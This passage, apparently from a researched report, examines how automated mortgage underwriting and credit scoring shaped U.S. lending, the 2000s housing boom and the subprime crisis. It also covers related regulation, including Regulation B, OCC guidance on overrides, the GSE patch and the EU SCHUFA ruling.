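| 72% | 5.8 | $277,000 |

Few people would have borrowed at the last of these ratios. Even in 2018, only about 7 percent of applicants had a DTI above 60 percent, and lenders rejected most of them. But a limit of 50 percent already raised the household's maximum loan by half, with no change in its income.

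### House prices around the first users

Lenders who adopted Loan Prospector got faster processing and looser rules at the same time, so comparing them before and after adoption would not separate the two effects. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan instead compared early users of Loan Prospector with early users of Desktop Underwriter. Both groups automated at about the same time, but at first only Loan Prospector came with new rules.

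The May 2026 version of their paper covers home purchase loans from 1992 to 1996 and compares borrowers in the same ZIP code, income quartile and year. Before the systems arrived, about 22 percent of loans exceeded 2.5 times income. That share then rose about 2 percentage points more at Loan Prospector lenders than at Desktop Underwriter lenders, a difference of roughly 10 percent of the earlier share. The average loan grew by an extra 5 percent of income, or $2,400 for a household earning $48,000.

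Aggressive lenders might have lent more whatever software they used. To check for this, the economists looked separately at FHA and veterans' loans and at loans sold to Fannie Mae, which were subject to other limits regardless of what Loan Prospector accepted. The effect on those loans was close to zero.

They then asked whether house prices rose faster where the Loan Prospector lenders did more business. They measured each ZIP code's exposure by these lenders' share of its loans in 1993, before any of them had the system. Where that share was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher, prices had risen an extra 1.8 percent by 1996. Prices in more and less exposed areas had moved together before 1994. Areas with many early Desktop Underwriter users had no significant extra growth, so faster processing alone probably did not raise prices.

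Extending the result to the whole country requires much stronger assumptions. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan combined their estimates with the enterprises' adoption figures and calculated that the spread of the new rules would have raised national house prices by 16 percent between 1993 and 2005. This assumes that later adopters affected prices as the first ones did, and that investors supplied the additional money without asking for higher interest rates. The second assumption is plausible for those years, but a comparison of ZIP codes cannot test it.

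*Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025), the first version of the paper, reported larger figures: an 18 percent rise in high-LTI lending and a national price effect of about 24 percent between 1993 and 2002, or three-quarters of the rise in real house prices. The local price effect hardly changed between versions, with an additional percentage point of market share associated with prices about 0.4 percent higher in each. The national figure fell because Johnson and Tzur-Ilan changed how they scaled up the local effect, so it deserves much less confidence than the local one.

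The systems may also have made house prices in different places move together. When lenders in two counties use the same software, a change to its rules reaches both on the same day. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured the correlation in yearly price growth between pairs of counties, and how strongly early users of the same system linked each pair. A link one standard deviation stronger raised the correlation by about 1 percentage point. For Desktop Underwriter, the effect appeared only when the data included 1999 to 2003, after Fannie Mae had changed its rules.

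This effect is small, but it weakens the protection that lenders and investors expected from spreading loans over many counties. That protection depends on a slump in one county not spreading to the others.

None of this contradicts Freddie Mac's finding that the DTI is a weak predictor of default. Its analysts estimated each borrower's risk from past loans, one loan at a time, which leaves out the effect on house prices when lenders across the country relax the same limit together. Higher prices then make the new loans look safer, because the loan-to-value ratio is calculated from the home's appraised value.

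### The argument that expectations drove the boom

Foote and colleagues accept that the new systems loosened income limits in the 1990s, but deny that this caused the boom of the 2000s. They attribute the boom to a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising. Their evidence is how the size of new mortgages varied with income.

If lenders relax an income limit, the people who gain most should be those the limit was holding back, and Foote and colleagues expect to find them mainly at lower incomes. If everyone expects prices to rise, households at all incomes should borrow more. Here is an invented example with two households:

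| | Loan on $40,000 income | Loan on $80,000 income | Second loan ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $90,000 | $180,000 | 2.0 |
| Lenders relax the income limit | $120,000 | $180,000 | 1.5 |
| Everyone expects higher prices | $120,000 | $240,000 | 2.0 |

In real data the comparison takes the form of a regression:

ln(loan) = α + β × ln(income)

A smaller β means loans rise less steeply with income, as in the second row of the table. Using lenders' reports and a household survey, Foote and colleagues found that β fell through the 1990s and stayed roughly level or rose slightly during the boom, while loans grew sharply at every income. Total mortgage debt also grew proportionally across income groups. They conclude that the loosening happened in the 1990s and had modest effects. It mainly let young people with some college education, whose earnings were likely to rise, buy homes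 a few years sooner.

Government policy is another possible explanation. Congress passed a law in 1992 that pushed the enterprises to buy more loans from low-income areas, and regulators strengthened an older law on lending in poor neighbourhoods. But studies comparing places just inside and just outside the reach of these laws found little effect on lending, and β stayed low after the policy goals had changed.

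Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that Foote and colleagues made two mistaken assumptions when they looked for an effect on house prices. The first was that lenders adopted the systems as soon as they came out in 1995. Most adopted them between 1997 and 2001, which fits the rise in national house prices better. The second was that prices would rise most in low-income areas. Among early Loan Prospector users, borrowing rose at all income levels, as the last row of the table shows, so the lack of a price gap between rich and poor areas would be weak evidence against a price effect.

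The first part of the reply is strong, since the enterprises' own figures show that use grew slowly. The second part is weaker because, although Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found no significant difference between income groups, their margin of error is wide enough that the difference could be larger than the average effect. The fall in β that Foote and colleagues found also suggests that the loosening in the 1990s favoured lower incomes to some extent.

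Their disagreement matters less for the crisis than it first appears. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan assume that use of the systems stopped growing after 2000 and that each adopter's effect on prices was complete within about three years. If so, the systems had finished pushing prices up by about 2002, three to five years before the most damaging loans were made. Expectations of rising prices explain those later years better. The two accounts could also be connected, because people who had watched prices climb since the mid-1990s had a reason to expect further increases. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan think their estimates may include some of this feedback.

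### From refusing borrowers to charging them more

Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, a sociologist's history of the FICO score in mortgage lending, describes how credit scores shifted lending from "control-by-screening" to "control-by-risk", a change that neither side of this debate measures. A lender that screens tries to tell good borrowers from bad ones and refuses the bad, while one that controls by risk places every borrower on a scale and sets terms according to their position. The PricewaterhouseCoopers Endowment for The Business of Government's *Credit Scoring and Loan Scoring* recorded the change as it happened, noting that lenders used scores to decide whether to make a loan and "increasingly, on what terms".

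Suppose again that a bad loan costs the lender $20,000, and that a borrower's odds of repaying are 5 to 1. A lender that earns $2,000 on each good loan must refuse this borrower. A lender free to set its price can approve the loan by charging enough to earn $4,000 on each good loan, because five good loans then cover one bad one.

If house prices fall and the loss on a bad loan rises to $50,000, every loan priced on the old forecast was too cheap. The shortfall is only $375 for a borrower with 80 to 1 odds of repaying, but $6,000 for one with odds of 5 to 1, who should have been charged $10,000. Lenders and investors who specialise in weak borrowers therefore depend most on the loss forecast, and loans made while prices were rising are a poor guide to losses when prices fall.

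Poon traces how the credit-score scale reached private investors. Freddie Mac used a score of 660 as a mark of sound credit, and the industry came to call lenders "prime" if they served borrowers above it and "subprime" if they served those below. Freddie Mac also worked with the securities-rating firm Standard & Poor's (S&P), which went on to build credit scores into LEVELS, its model for rating pools of mortgages. In 1998, 30 percent of non-prime loans had a credit score in their underwriting file, and by 2003 virtually all did.

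S&P also offered to check private lenders' underwriting software. A developer sent it data on 10,000 to 15,000 randomly chosen loans, plus 1,000 that had gone bad, and S&P tested how well the software ranked them. S&P repeated the test twice a year, and the developer had to promise not to alter the system without telling S&P. Lenders had an incentive to take part because S&P could then rate their loans more easily.

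Investors who would never see a borrower's file could now compare loans from lenders across the country by a single number. Before, they had relied on averages for a whole pool, such as its interest rate, and on letter grades that described each loan much more vaguely. Poon concludes that private firms built the subprime market out of tools that the enterprises had promoted to control risk. Her documents and interviews are good evidence that the tools spread this way. They can't show how much smaller the subprime market would have been without the tools, since investors seeking high returns might have settled for cruder measures.

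Fannie Mae took a similar step in Desktop Underwriter with its Expanded Approval loans. For some borrowers with blemished credit, the system could now approve the loan for purchase by Fannie Mae at a higher price instead of sending the file to an underwriter for review, as it would have done before.

### Who underwrote the subprime loans

Almost every non-prime loan file had a score by 2003, but software did not necessarily make the decision. The 2006 retrospective *Automated Underwriting* reports that people typically still underwrote the weaker subprime loans. If so, people approved many of the loans that later performed worst.

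The statement is short and gives no figures, but the post appeared while subprime lending was still booming, before anyone needed to shift blame for it. Poon gives more weight to software, listing several systems built by firms outside the enterprises and counting Countrywide's CLUES among the early subprime ones. But Countrywide first built CLUES for its ordinary loans, so a system's existence is weak evidence of which loan files a lender put through it.

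The two sources are consistent if subprime staff looked up a borrower's score and down payment on a price sheet and then decided on the loan themselves. Investors would then have had a credit score for each loan without any automated decision, which would also explain why Rajan and colleagues found that subprime interest rates followed scores so closely by 2006. The retrospective does not mention Alt-A loans, which went to people with better credit but often without full proof of income, and lenders may well have automated more of those.

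Software could still have encouraged carelessness among lenders who did not let it make their decisions. In Zhao's history, Hank Cunningham, a former mortgage bank president, dates the decline of documentation to automated underwriting, because lenders began to collect only what the systems required. Richard Cordray, a former attorney general of Ohio, offers another explanation in the same history, that lenders came to feel they hardly needed good borrowers because they could always foreclose and sell the house. That belief depends on rising prices and would have been just as dangerous to a lender that did not use automated underwriting.

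### How the two channels' loans performed

During the boom, lenders could sell their loans to the enterprises or to private firms that securitised them without a government-sponsored guarantee. The loans in the two channels were very different. FHFA compared loans that lenders made from 2001 to 2008, and National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA releases data on Fannie and Freddie single-family mortgages for 2001-2008* summarises its results:

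| FICO score | Loans the enterprises bought | Loans in private securities |
|---|---|---|
| Above 660 | 84% | 47% |
| 620 to 660 | 11% | 21% |
| Below 620 | 5% | 32% |

Fannie Mae's own analysis gives nearly the same split for 2004 to 2006. In that analysis, 84 percent of the enterprises' loans had a loan-to-value ratio of 80 percent or less, compared with 72 percent of the private ones. That gap may understate the difference in risk, because many buyers in those years took out a second loan to cover the down payment, and a ratio based on the first loan alone would leave that debt out.

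The private loans defaulted much more often. A third of the subprime loans from 2006 that Rajan and colleagues studied defaulted within two years.

A fair comparison with the enterprises' loans has to look at borrowers with similar scores. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, made such a comparison for its 2011 final report. According to HousingWire's *Subprime loans by Fannie, Freddie performed ‘better’, FCIC says* (2011), the commission found that the enterprises' subprime loans had "performed significantly better" than those in private securities. Among borrowers with scores below 660, about 6 percent of the enterprises' loans were seriously delinquent at the end of 2008, compared with about 28 percent of the private ones.

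Part of this gap comes from differences in scores within the group. By FHFA's figures, about 60 percent of the private loans below 660 were also below 620, compared with about 30 percent of the enterprises' loans. But if borrowers below 620 defaulted three times as often as those between 620 and 660, this would make the private loans only about a third worse overall, and they were more than four times worse. The rest must come from something other than the score. Possible causes include loan terms, missing documents and careless checking. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, counted 1.4 million non-prime loans made from 2000 to 2007 that were seriously delinquent at the end of 2009, and found higher rates of serious delinquency among certain adjustable-rate products.

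The comparison is reassuring about the enterprises' systems, but it tests the whole channel, not just their software. The enterprises refused some kinds of loan outright, could make lenders buy back faulty ones, and did not put every loan they bought through their own software. Loans that did better than private subprime loans could still do badly. Mortgage losses brought both enterprises close to collapse, and the government took control of them in September 2008. Their systems ranked borrowers fairly well, but the companies did not hold enough capital for a national fall in house prices.

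### What the Commission and its dissenters said

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report describes how Wall Street overtook Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in securitising mortgages. When the refinancing wave among prime borrowers ran out, private firms turned to higher-yield loans that the two enterprises could not buy, either because the loans were too large or the borrowers fell short of the enterprises' standards. At the height of the boom, in 2005 and 2006, private firms securitised a third more loans than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

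The enterprises account for 82 percent of the lending in FHFA's data, according to HousingWire's summary. That share seems to conflict with this account, but the data also cover the refinancing boom of 2001 to 2003, when the enterprises dominated, and 2008, when private securitisation had almost stopped. They probably also omit some private loans, such as the very large ones.

The majority of the Commission concluded that the crisis was avoidable. HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* quotes the Commission's report as saying that warning signs "were ignored or discounted". When the Commission criticized models, it mainly faulted financial firms and rating agencies for letting mathematics replace judgment in assessing risk. That criticism applies much more to models such as LEVELS than to Desktop Underwriter. In November 2007, after the subprime market had collapsed,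 S&P raised LEVELS' default predictions for loans without documents by about 60 percent. Until then, investors had bought these loans on ratings that S&P now considered far too optimistic.

Four of the ten members dissented. One of them, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy for pushing the enterprises and others to lower their standards. His argument would give automated underwriting a larger role in the crisis, because the enterprises relaxed their standards largely through their software. But it depends on how many of their loans were risky. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think-tank, objected that Wallison had labelled millions of mortgages "high risk" that were not. The think-tank was involved in the political dispute, but the delinquency figures support its objection, because the enterprises' loans became delinquent less often than private subprime loans.

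The three other dissenters stressed a worldwide surge of credit and noted that house prices had also boomed in countries such as Spain, Ireland and the United Kingdom. None of those countries had Loan Prospector, which weakens the case for blaming American underwriting software. The software could still have added to a boom in the United States that had other causes.

### Bad machine decisions or misplaced trust

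The crisis would count as a failure of machine decisions if automated systems had accepted large numbers of bad loans that careful people would have refused, but little of the evidence suggests that they did. Loans from the channel that relied most on automated underwriting did far better than private ones, even among borrowers with weak credit. People typically underwrote the weakest subprime loans manually. Software did rate the loans at Countrywide, but managers had removed the staff who checked the data it used.

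Misplaced trust is easier to document. Lenders made loans as if Freddie Mac's finding about debt-to-income ratios covered unverified incomes, investors relied on scores alone, and S&P kept rating the loans with a model built on earlier loans. People made each of these decisions, often with a fee or bonus at stake, and some had audit reports that gave reasons to decide otherwise.

Even so, better judgment about models would probably not have prevented the crisis. Borrowers at every income level, lenders with and without underwriting software, and investors in several countries all acted as if house prices would not fall far, and that assumption caused most of the damage. A careful underwriter in 2005 who shared it would have approved many of the same loans.

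The systems themselves contributed earlier and less visibly. The 36 percent limit had been a poor guide to any one borrower's risk, but it had limited household borrowing according to income, however much households expected prices to rise. Once the enterprises' software accepted higher ratios, a lender that kept the old limit would only have lost customers to competitors.

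## How regulators treated automated credit decisions

Lenders that wanted to disagree with their software faced pressure from legislators and regulators as well as from competitors. Even before the enterprises built their systems, legislators and regulators had begun to make some credit decisions riskier to defend than others. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating. Regulation B, which implements the act, covers credit decisions of every kind, whether made by a person or by a scorecard.

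### When a scorecard counts as sound

The Act forbids lenders to consider an applicant's race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. Age is a partial exception, and how far a lender may use it depends on the lender's system. Regulation B, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically" and determines, alone or together with other information, whether they are creditworthy. Such a system qualifies as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions:

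- Its developers compared creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
- They built it to evaluate creditworthiness, in the lender's legitimate business interest.
- They developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when it stops predicting well.

Any other system is "judgmental" in the eyes of the law, which puts it in the same class as an underwriter reading a file.

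*Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, explains how lenders may use age. A lender whose scoring system qualifies as statistically sound may give points for age, as long as applicants aged 62 or over get at least as many as anyone younger. If people in their fifties get 12 points, a seventy-year-old must get at least 12, even if the lender's records show that seventy-year-olds repay less often. A lender with a judgmental system may use age only to interpret something else about the individual, such as a short time in a job.

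Regulation B sets a sensible standard for a scorecard's accuracy, including regular revalidation, but a lender can avoid it by leaving out age. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, a trade question-and-answer page, points out that this definition only determines whether a system may use age as a predictive factor, and that a lender may legally automate its decisions with a system that fails to meet the standard.

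### From a score to the reasons for a denial

Under Regulation B, a lender that turns down an application must send a notice within 30 days that either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant they can ask for them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action* does not let the lender give as its reason that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

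Take the illustrative scorecard from earlier, which starts at 100 points and has a cutoff of 80, and add two features. An applicant has recent late payments, a 10 percent down payment, eight months in her job and six months of savings. The lender compares her points with the average for applicants who only just passed:

| Feature | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
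| Late payments | −20 | −6 | 14 |
| Down payment | −20 | −14 | 6 |
| Time in job | −6 | −1 | 5 |
| Savings | +8 | +2 | None |
| **Total, with the starting 100** | **62** | **81** | |

A lender that refuses an applicant because her score of 62 is below the cutoff of 80 can't simply tell her that. It has to give the facts behind the score, such as recent late payments, a small down payment and a short time in her job. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over Regulation B in 2011. According to its official commentary, lenders must state the principal reasons for a refusal but don't have to give a fixed number of them.

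Her late payments and small down payment each took 20 points off her score, but the notice lists late payments first because most people who just pass also have small down payments. The order depends on whom she is compared with. The average past borrower in the earlier example had about 6 points on each feature, so against that average she is 26 points short on both, and the two reasons tie. Because the notice only lists reasons, it leaves out how close she came, and that either a clean record or a larger down payment alone would have raised her score to 102.

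Automated underwriting made refusals harder to explain. Freddie Mac kept Loan Prospector's formula secret, so a lender that refused someone only because the system had returned a "caution" had to explain a rating it could not inspect. If an underwriter read the file and refused the loan for their own reasons, the lender could state those reasons honestly. The duty to give reasons was therefore an argument for keeping a person in the process, though a weak one, since a lender could also fill in the applicant's notice with any weaknesses visible in the file.

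The credit bureau does not have to give reasons for a rejection. When a lender rejects an applicant based on a bureau's report, the notice must state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it, according to a Federal Reserve compliance document. An applicant rejected because of a credit score has to ask the lender for the reasons, and the lender may know little about how the bureau produced the score.

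### What examiners wanted to know about overrides

The OCC issued its guidance on credit scoring in 1997, as scoring was spreading into mortgages. The guidance, which included instructions for examiners, broadly favoured scoring because models could speed up approvals, control losses and apply a bank's criteria consistently. But examiners had found untrained staff, poor records, models applied to people they had not been built for, and too many overrides.

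The OCC classified overrides by reason. A policy override follows a special rule that management has set for certain applications. An informational override rests on facts the model did not have, such as large deposits at the bank. An intuitive override rests on "gut feeling". Banks were to count each kind, track the loans' performance, and phase out any kind that the results did not justify. This resembles the test that an earlier section applied to human review. A bank that ran it would have learned, at least for the loans it approved, whether its underwriters' judgment added anything to the model's predictions.

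The OCC measured high-side overrides as a share of applicants above the cutoff and low-side overrides as a share of those below it. If the system's accept is treated as roughly equivalent to scoring above the cutoff, the 2018–19 mortgage applications that Bhutta and colleagues studied had a high-side override rate of 6.9 percent and a low-side rate of 39.6 percent.

Bankers had heard that examiners looked for discrimination when overrides passed 10 percent. BankersOnline told a reader that this was "more or less right" but that the figure was not in the examination procedures. Whether mortgage lenders exceeded it depends on the denominator. In 2018 and 2019, lenders disagreed with the systems on about 9 percent of all applications, but their low-side override rate, the share of applications they approved among those the system had not supported, was about four times the 10 percent threshold.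 A cautious compliance officer who did not know which rate the examiner would use had a reason to discourage such approvals.

The OCC also addressed how banks counted overrides. Some banks sent applicants in a middle band, for instance from 190 to 210 points, to an analyst and left that band out of their override figures. The OCC wanted these banks to use 210 as the cutoff, so that the analyst's approvals in the band would count as overrides and the bank could see how those loans performed. A "refer" result from automated mortgage underwriting works much like the middle band. On the OCC's reasoning, a lender should track the referred loans its underwriters approve, even though those loans were sent to them for judgment.

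### Why consistency was the safer course

The fair-lending part of the guidance gives the clearest reason for a bank to stay close to the score. The OCC reasoned that if a bank decides on scores alone, two applicants with different scores are not similar, so approving one and refusing the other is not disparate treatment. Once staff can override the score, an examiner can ask why they approved one applicant who scored 75 and refused another with the same score. The OCC told examiners to look particularly at overrides, and to compare both the approvals and the refusals.

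This was reasonable advice, given what the Boston study had found about flawed files in 1990 and how hard it was for examiners to prove discrimination there. It also meant that an underwriter's exception created evidence against the bank, while a refusal that followed the score did not. Banks that decided by score alone were still exposed at an earlier stage, because staff might help one applicant tidy up an application and not another.

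The OCC was tougher on accuracy. Vendors often called a model valid as long as it kept ranking people correctly, and the OCC showed how that could mislead a bank. In its example, a score of 200 once meant 60 good accounts for every bad one, and later only 30. The ranking had not changed, but the share of bad accounts had doubled, from about 1.6 to 3.2 percent. The OCC noted that the quality of new loans usually becomes clear only after 18 to 24 months, and that developing and validating a new model takes another 12 to 24. A bank could therefore lend for two and a half to four years on a model that was no longer accurate, unless it moved the cutoff in the meantime. Something similar happened with the subprime loans of 2001 to 2006.

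The OCC did not supervise the many mortgage lenders that were not national banks. It told managers at the banks it did supervise to "understand the credit scoring models thoroughly", including those bought from vendors, but nobody outside Freddie Mac could understand Loan Prospector that well. Examiners still found faults, and Stephen Van Meter of the OCC said in 2001 that they were discovering more and more fundamentally flawed scoring models in fair-lending examinations, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OCC Finds Growing Trend in Flawed Credit Score Models* (2001).

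### The model-risk rules of 2011 and their repeal

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC extended this supervision from credit scores to banks' models in general, in guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The agencies asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism of a model by people who understand it, have some independence from its developers and have enough standing to get it changed. They also asked for outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. A compliance vendor's blog post, *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026), reports that fintechs, insurers and asset managers based their own frameworks on the guidance because they had nothing more concrete. The vendor sells to such firms, so it may overstate how widely they did this.

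On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds both the 2011 guidance and the 1997 guidance on credit scoring, including its instructions on counting and tracking overrides. The new text still discusses validation, monitoring, governance and vendors' products, but it differs from the old in three ways that matter for automated lending:

- **Force.** Banks that ignore it will face no supervisory criticism for doing so.
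- **Size.** The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with unusual exposure to models may also find it relevant.
- **Scope.** It leaves out generative AI and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. They planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of both.

It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. A statistical scorecard is still a model under this definition. A lender's own minimum score of 660 probably is not, and a system that only encodes an underwriter's rules may not be either, although a refusal based on either can be just as firm.

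The OCC said that it acted on supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and a single set of expectations probably did fit small banks badly. A bank that keeps its loans has its own money at risk and may keep validating its models even if no one insists. A bank that sells most of its loans has less reason to, so the examiner's question mattered most for such lenders. Lenders that sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still have to follow those companies' rules on AI.

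### Unequal effects and complex models

Regulators had also limited what could go into a model. Regulation B's "effects test" could make a lender liable for disparate impact. The lender could defend a rule with unequal effects as a business necessity, unless a comparably predictive alternative would do less harm. The OCC's 1997 version was fairly lenient. If a variable was statistically related to loan performance and had an understandable connection to creditworthiness, the OCC would not inquire further.

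On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the effects test. Its page *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that the Act "does not recognize disparate-impact liability". The new commentary, quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026), still prohibits a neutral criterion that works as a proxy for a protected characteristic if the lender designed or applied it with that intention.

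If two variables predict default equally well, but using one of them means rejecting twice as many creditworthy black applicants, the old text gave a lender that knew this a legal reason to use the other. The new text lets the lender keep using the first, provided it did not choose that variable in order to reject black applicants. The change affects automated decisions most, because unintended effects are the main way a model that does not use race as an input can produce unequal results.

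Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the CFPB had never taken this position before and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it. Two fair-housing and community groups sued in May, together with two companies that help lenders measure bias in their models and so have a commercial interest in the old rule. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and the rule took effect on July 21. Written arguments will run until January 12, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), an announcement on behalf of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

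Lenders that follow the CFPB's rule may avoid liability even if a court later finds it invalid, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects anyone who conforms in good faith to an official CFPB rule. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that a revived effects test would therefore apply mainly to future conduct. Mortgage lenders have less freedom than other creditors because the Fair Housing Act, which the CFPB's rule does not change, also covers home loans. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

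The CFPB has also withdrawn its guidance on explaining complex models, but lenders must still explain denials. Regulation B includes sample denial forms with a checklist of reasons, and a lender that uses them properly has met its duty. In a September 2023 circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that a lender whose AI model refused someone for a reason not on the checklist could not just tick the nearest box. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025 a 2022 circular on denials based on complex algorithms. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular as withdrawn too.

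A lender that uses a machine-learning model must still give the specific principal reasons for an adverse decision. Appendix C to Regulation B, which contains the sample forms, makes clear that checking the closest reason on the form does not meet this requirement if the lender actually relied on a different one. The withdrawals removed the CFPB's explanation of how this rule applies to AI models but left the rule in place.

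### The GSE patch

Regulation B made it easier to defend a decision that followed a score, and a mortgage rule that took effect in January 2014 went further. After the crisis, Congress had required mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that the borrower could repay, and borrowers could sue a lender that had not. The 2014 rule protected lenders against such claims on "qualified mortgages," which included loans that the enterprises would buy.

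The CFPB's general definition of a qualified mortgage set a debt-to-income limit of 43 percent. In 2013 the CFPB added a temporary category of qualified mortgage for loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy or guarantee while under government control (CFPB, Federal Register, 2020). Lenders called this category the GSE (government-sponsored enterprise) patch. They commonly used results from Desktop Underwriter or Loan Prospector to show that a loan was eligible.

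A loan to a borrower who earned $6,000 a month and would owe $2,820 of it in debt payments, a DTI of 47 percent, failed the general definition. If Desktop Underwriter approved the loan as eligible, it was a qualified mortgage anyway. If a bank's underwriter judged the same borrower safe and approved a loan that the enterprises would not take, the bank did not get the legal protection of a qualified mortgage, however good the underwriter's reasons were.

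The loan only had to be eligible, so the lender could keep it and still have the protection. Lenders therefore had a legal reason, besides any trust in the software, to follow the systems on loans they did not sell, and they usually did so in 2018 and 2019, while the patch was in force.

The patch's effect on lending should have been largest for borrowers with DTIs above 43 percent but within the software's limit. The CFPB postponed the patch's end more than once to protect access to credit, so it evidently thought that many of these borrowers depended on it. The postponements don't show how many loans lenders would otherwise have refused. The patch was to expire by January 10, 2021. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues Final Rule Extending the GSE Patch* moved the end to the date when lenders would have to comply with a new general definition. That date was July 1, 2021,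 until the CFPB postponed it to October 1, 2022, citing the pandemic. ABA Banking Journal reported that, after July 1, 2021, the agreements under which the Treasury supports the enterprises restricted purchases that relied on the patch, so in practice it probably ended sooner.

The new definition replaces the 43 percent limit with a limit on the loan's price. For most loans, the annual percentage rate must be less than 2.25 percentage points above the average rate offered to prime borrowers, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Third Issue 2021* (2021). If that average is 6 percent, a loan to the borrower with the 47 percent ratio is a qualified mortgage at any annual percentage rate below 8.25 percent, and the lender does not need an enterprise's approval.

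A loan's price reflects its risk only if the lender has judged that risk correctly. In 2005 and 2006 lenders based prices on loss forecasts that were far too low, so a price-based test would have passed some of the most underpriced loans. The CFPB kept one part of the enterprises' standards, which may prove to be the more useful part. Lenders get a safe harbour for verifying income and debts by certain of the enterprises' methods, so the protection now applies to verification, which Countrywide had taken away from its underwriters.

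### What each decision could cost the lender

Put together, the rules and contracts of the patch years gave a bank selling to the enterprises four quite different positions:

| | System accepted the loan | System did not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lender approves** | Buyer waives the credit warranties, and the loan is a qualified mortgage | Lender answers for the credit judgment, may lack protection above 43 percent DTI, and may have to show that it treated similar applicants alike |
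| **Lender refuses** | Lender must give specific reasons and may have to explain why it approved people with similar scores | Lender must give specific reasons, but the rating helps to explain the refusal |

Lenders faced possible legal risk in three of the four combinations of the system's recommendation and the lender's decision. The exception was approving a loan the system had accepted. The model-risk guidance addressed the quality of the system's answers, but it applied to banks and gave their examiners no authority over how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac built their software. The clearest case of an agency insisting on human judgment is the FHA's requirement, from 2013 to 2016, that people underwrite certain loans. Many lenders seem to have responded by refusing those borrowers.

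The OCC wanted banks to keep overrides that worked, so none of this means that regulators intended to hand decisions to software. But proving that an override works takes two years of payment records, and a bank could immediately avoid the need for proof by not overriding.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The German credit bureau SCHUFA argued that the article did not apply to it because it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions.

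A lender refused a loan to a German woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act, so she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

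In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 7, 2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. It also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the credit bureau SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally did not know how the score was calculated. American applicants face much the same problem when they are notified that the credit bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it.

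Commentators disagree about how natural this reading is. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) says it is not obvious that a score is a decision, and notes that the CJEU relied on the referring court's description of how banks behave. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that having a human in the process does not help if that person follows the score almost every time.

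A judge asking whether the software's rating settled the matter would reach a mixed conclusion about American mortgage lending. In 2018 and 2019, lenders nearly always followed a recommendation to accept, but they also approved four in ten applicants who received a poor rating. The conclusion might differ for a single lender that rejected nearly all poorly rated applicants, so the same software could be making decisions at one company and informing them at another.

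The CJEU's judgment did not ban credit scores. The GDPR allows an automated decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's provision on scoring, Paragraph 31 of its data protection law, was enough, because it regulated how lenders use a score and not how a bureau produces one. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. The ruling by itself therefore changed neither the German statute nor any lender's cutoff.

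A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a cutoff makes it more likely that the credit score itself counts as an automated decision, which would require the credit bureau to give meaningful information about the score's logic. To avoid this, the bank has to let other evidence change the outcome often enough to matter, which means paying someone to review applications it could have refused at no cost.

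## Which lending decisions people still make, and what AI agents change

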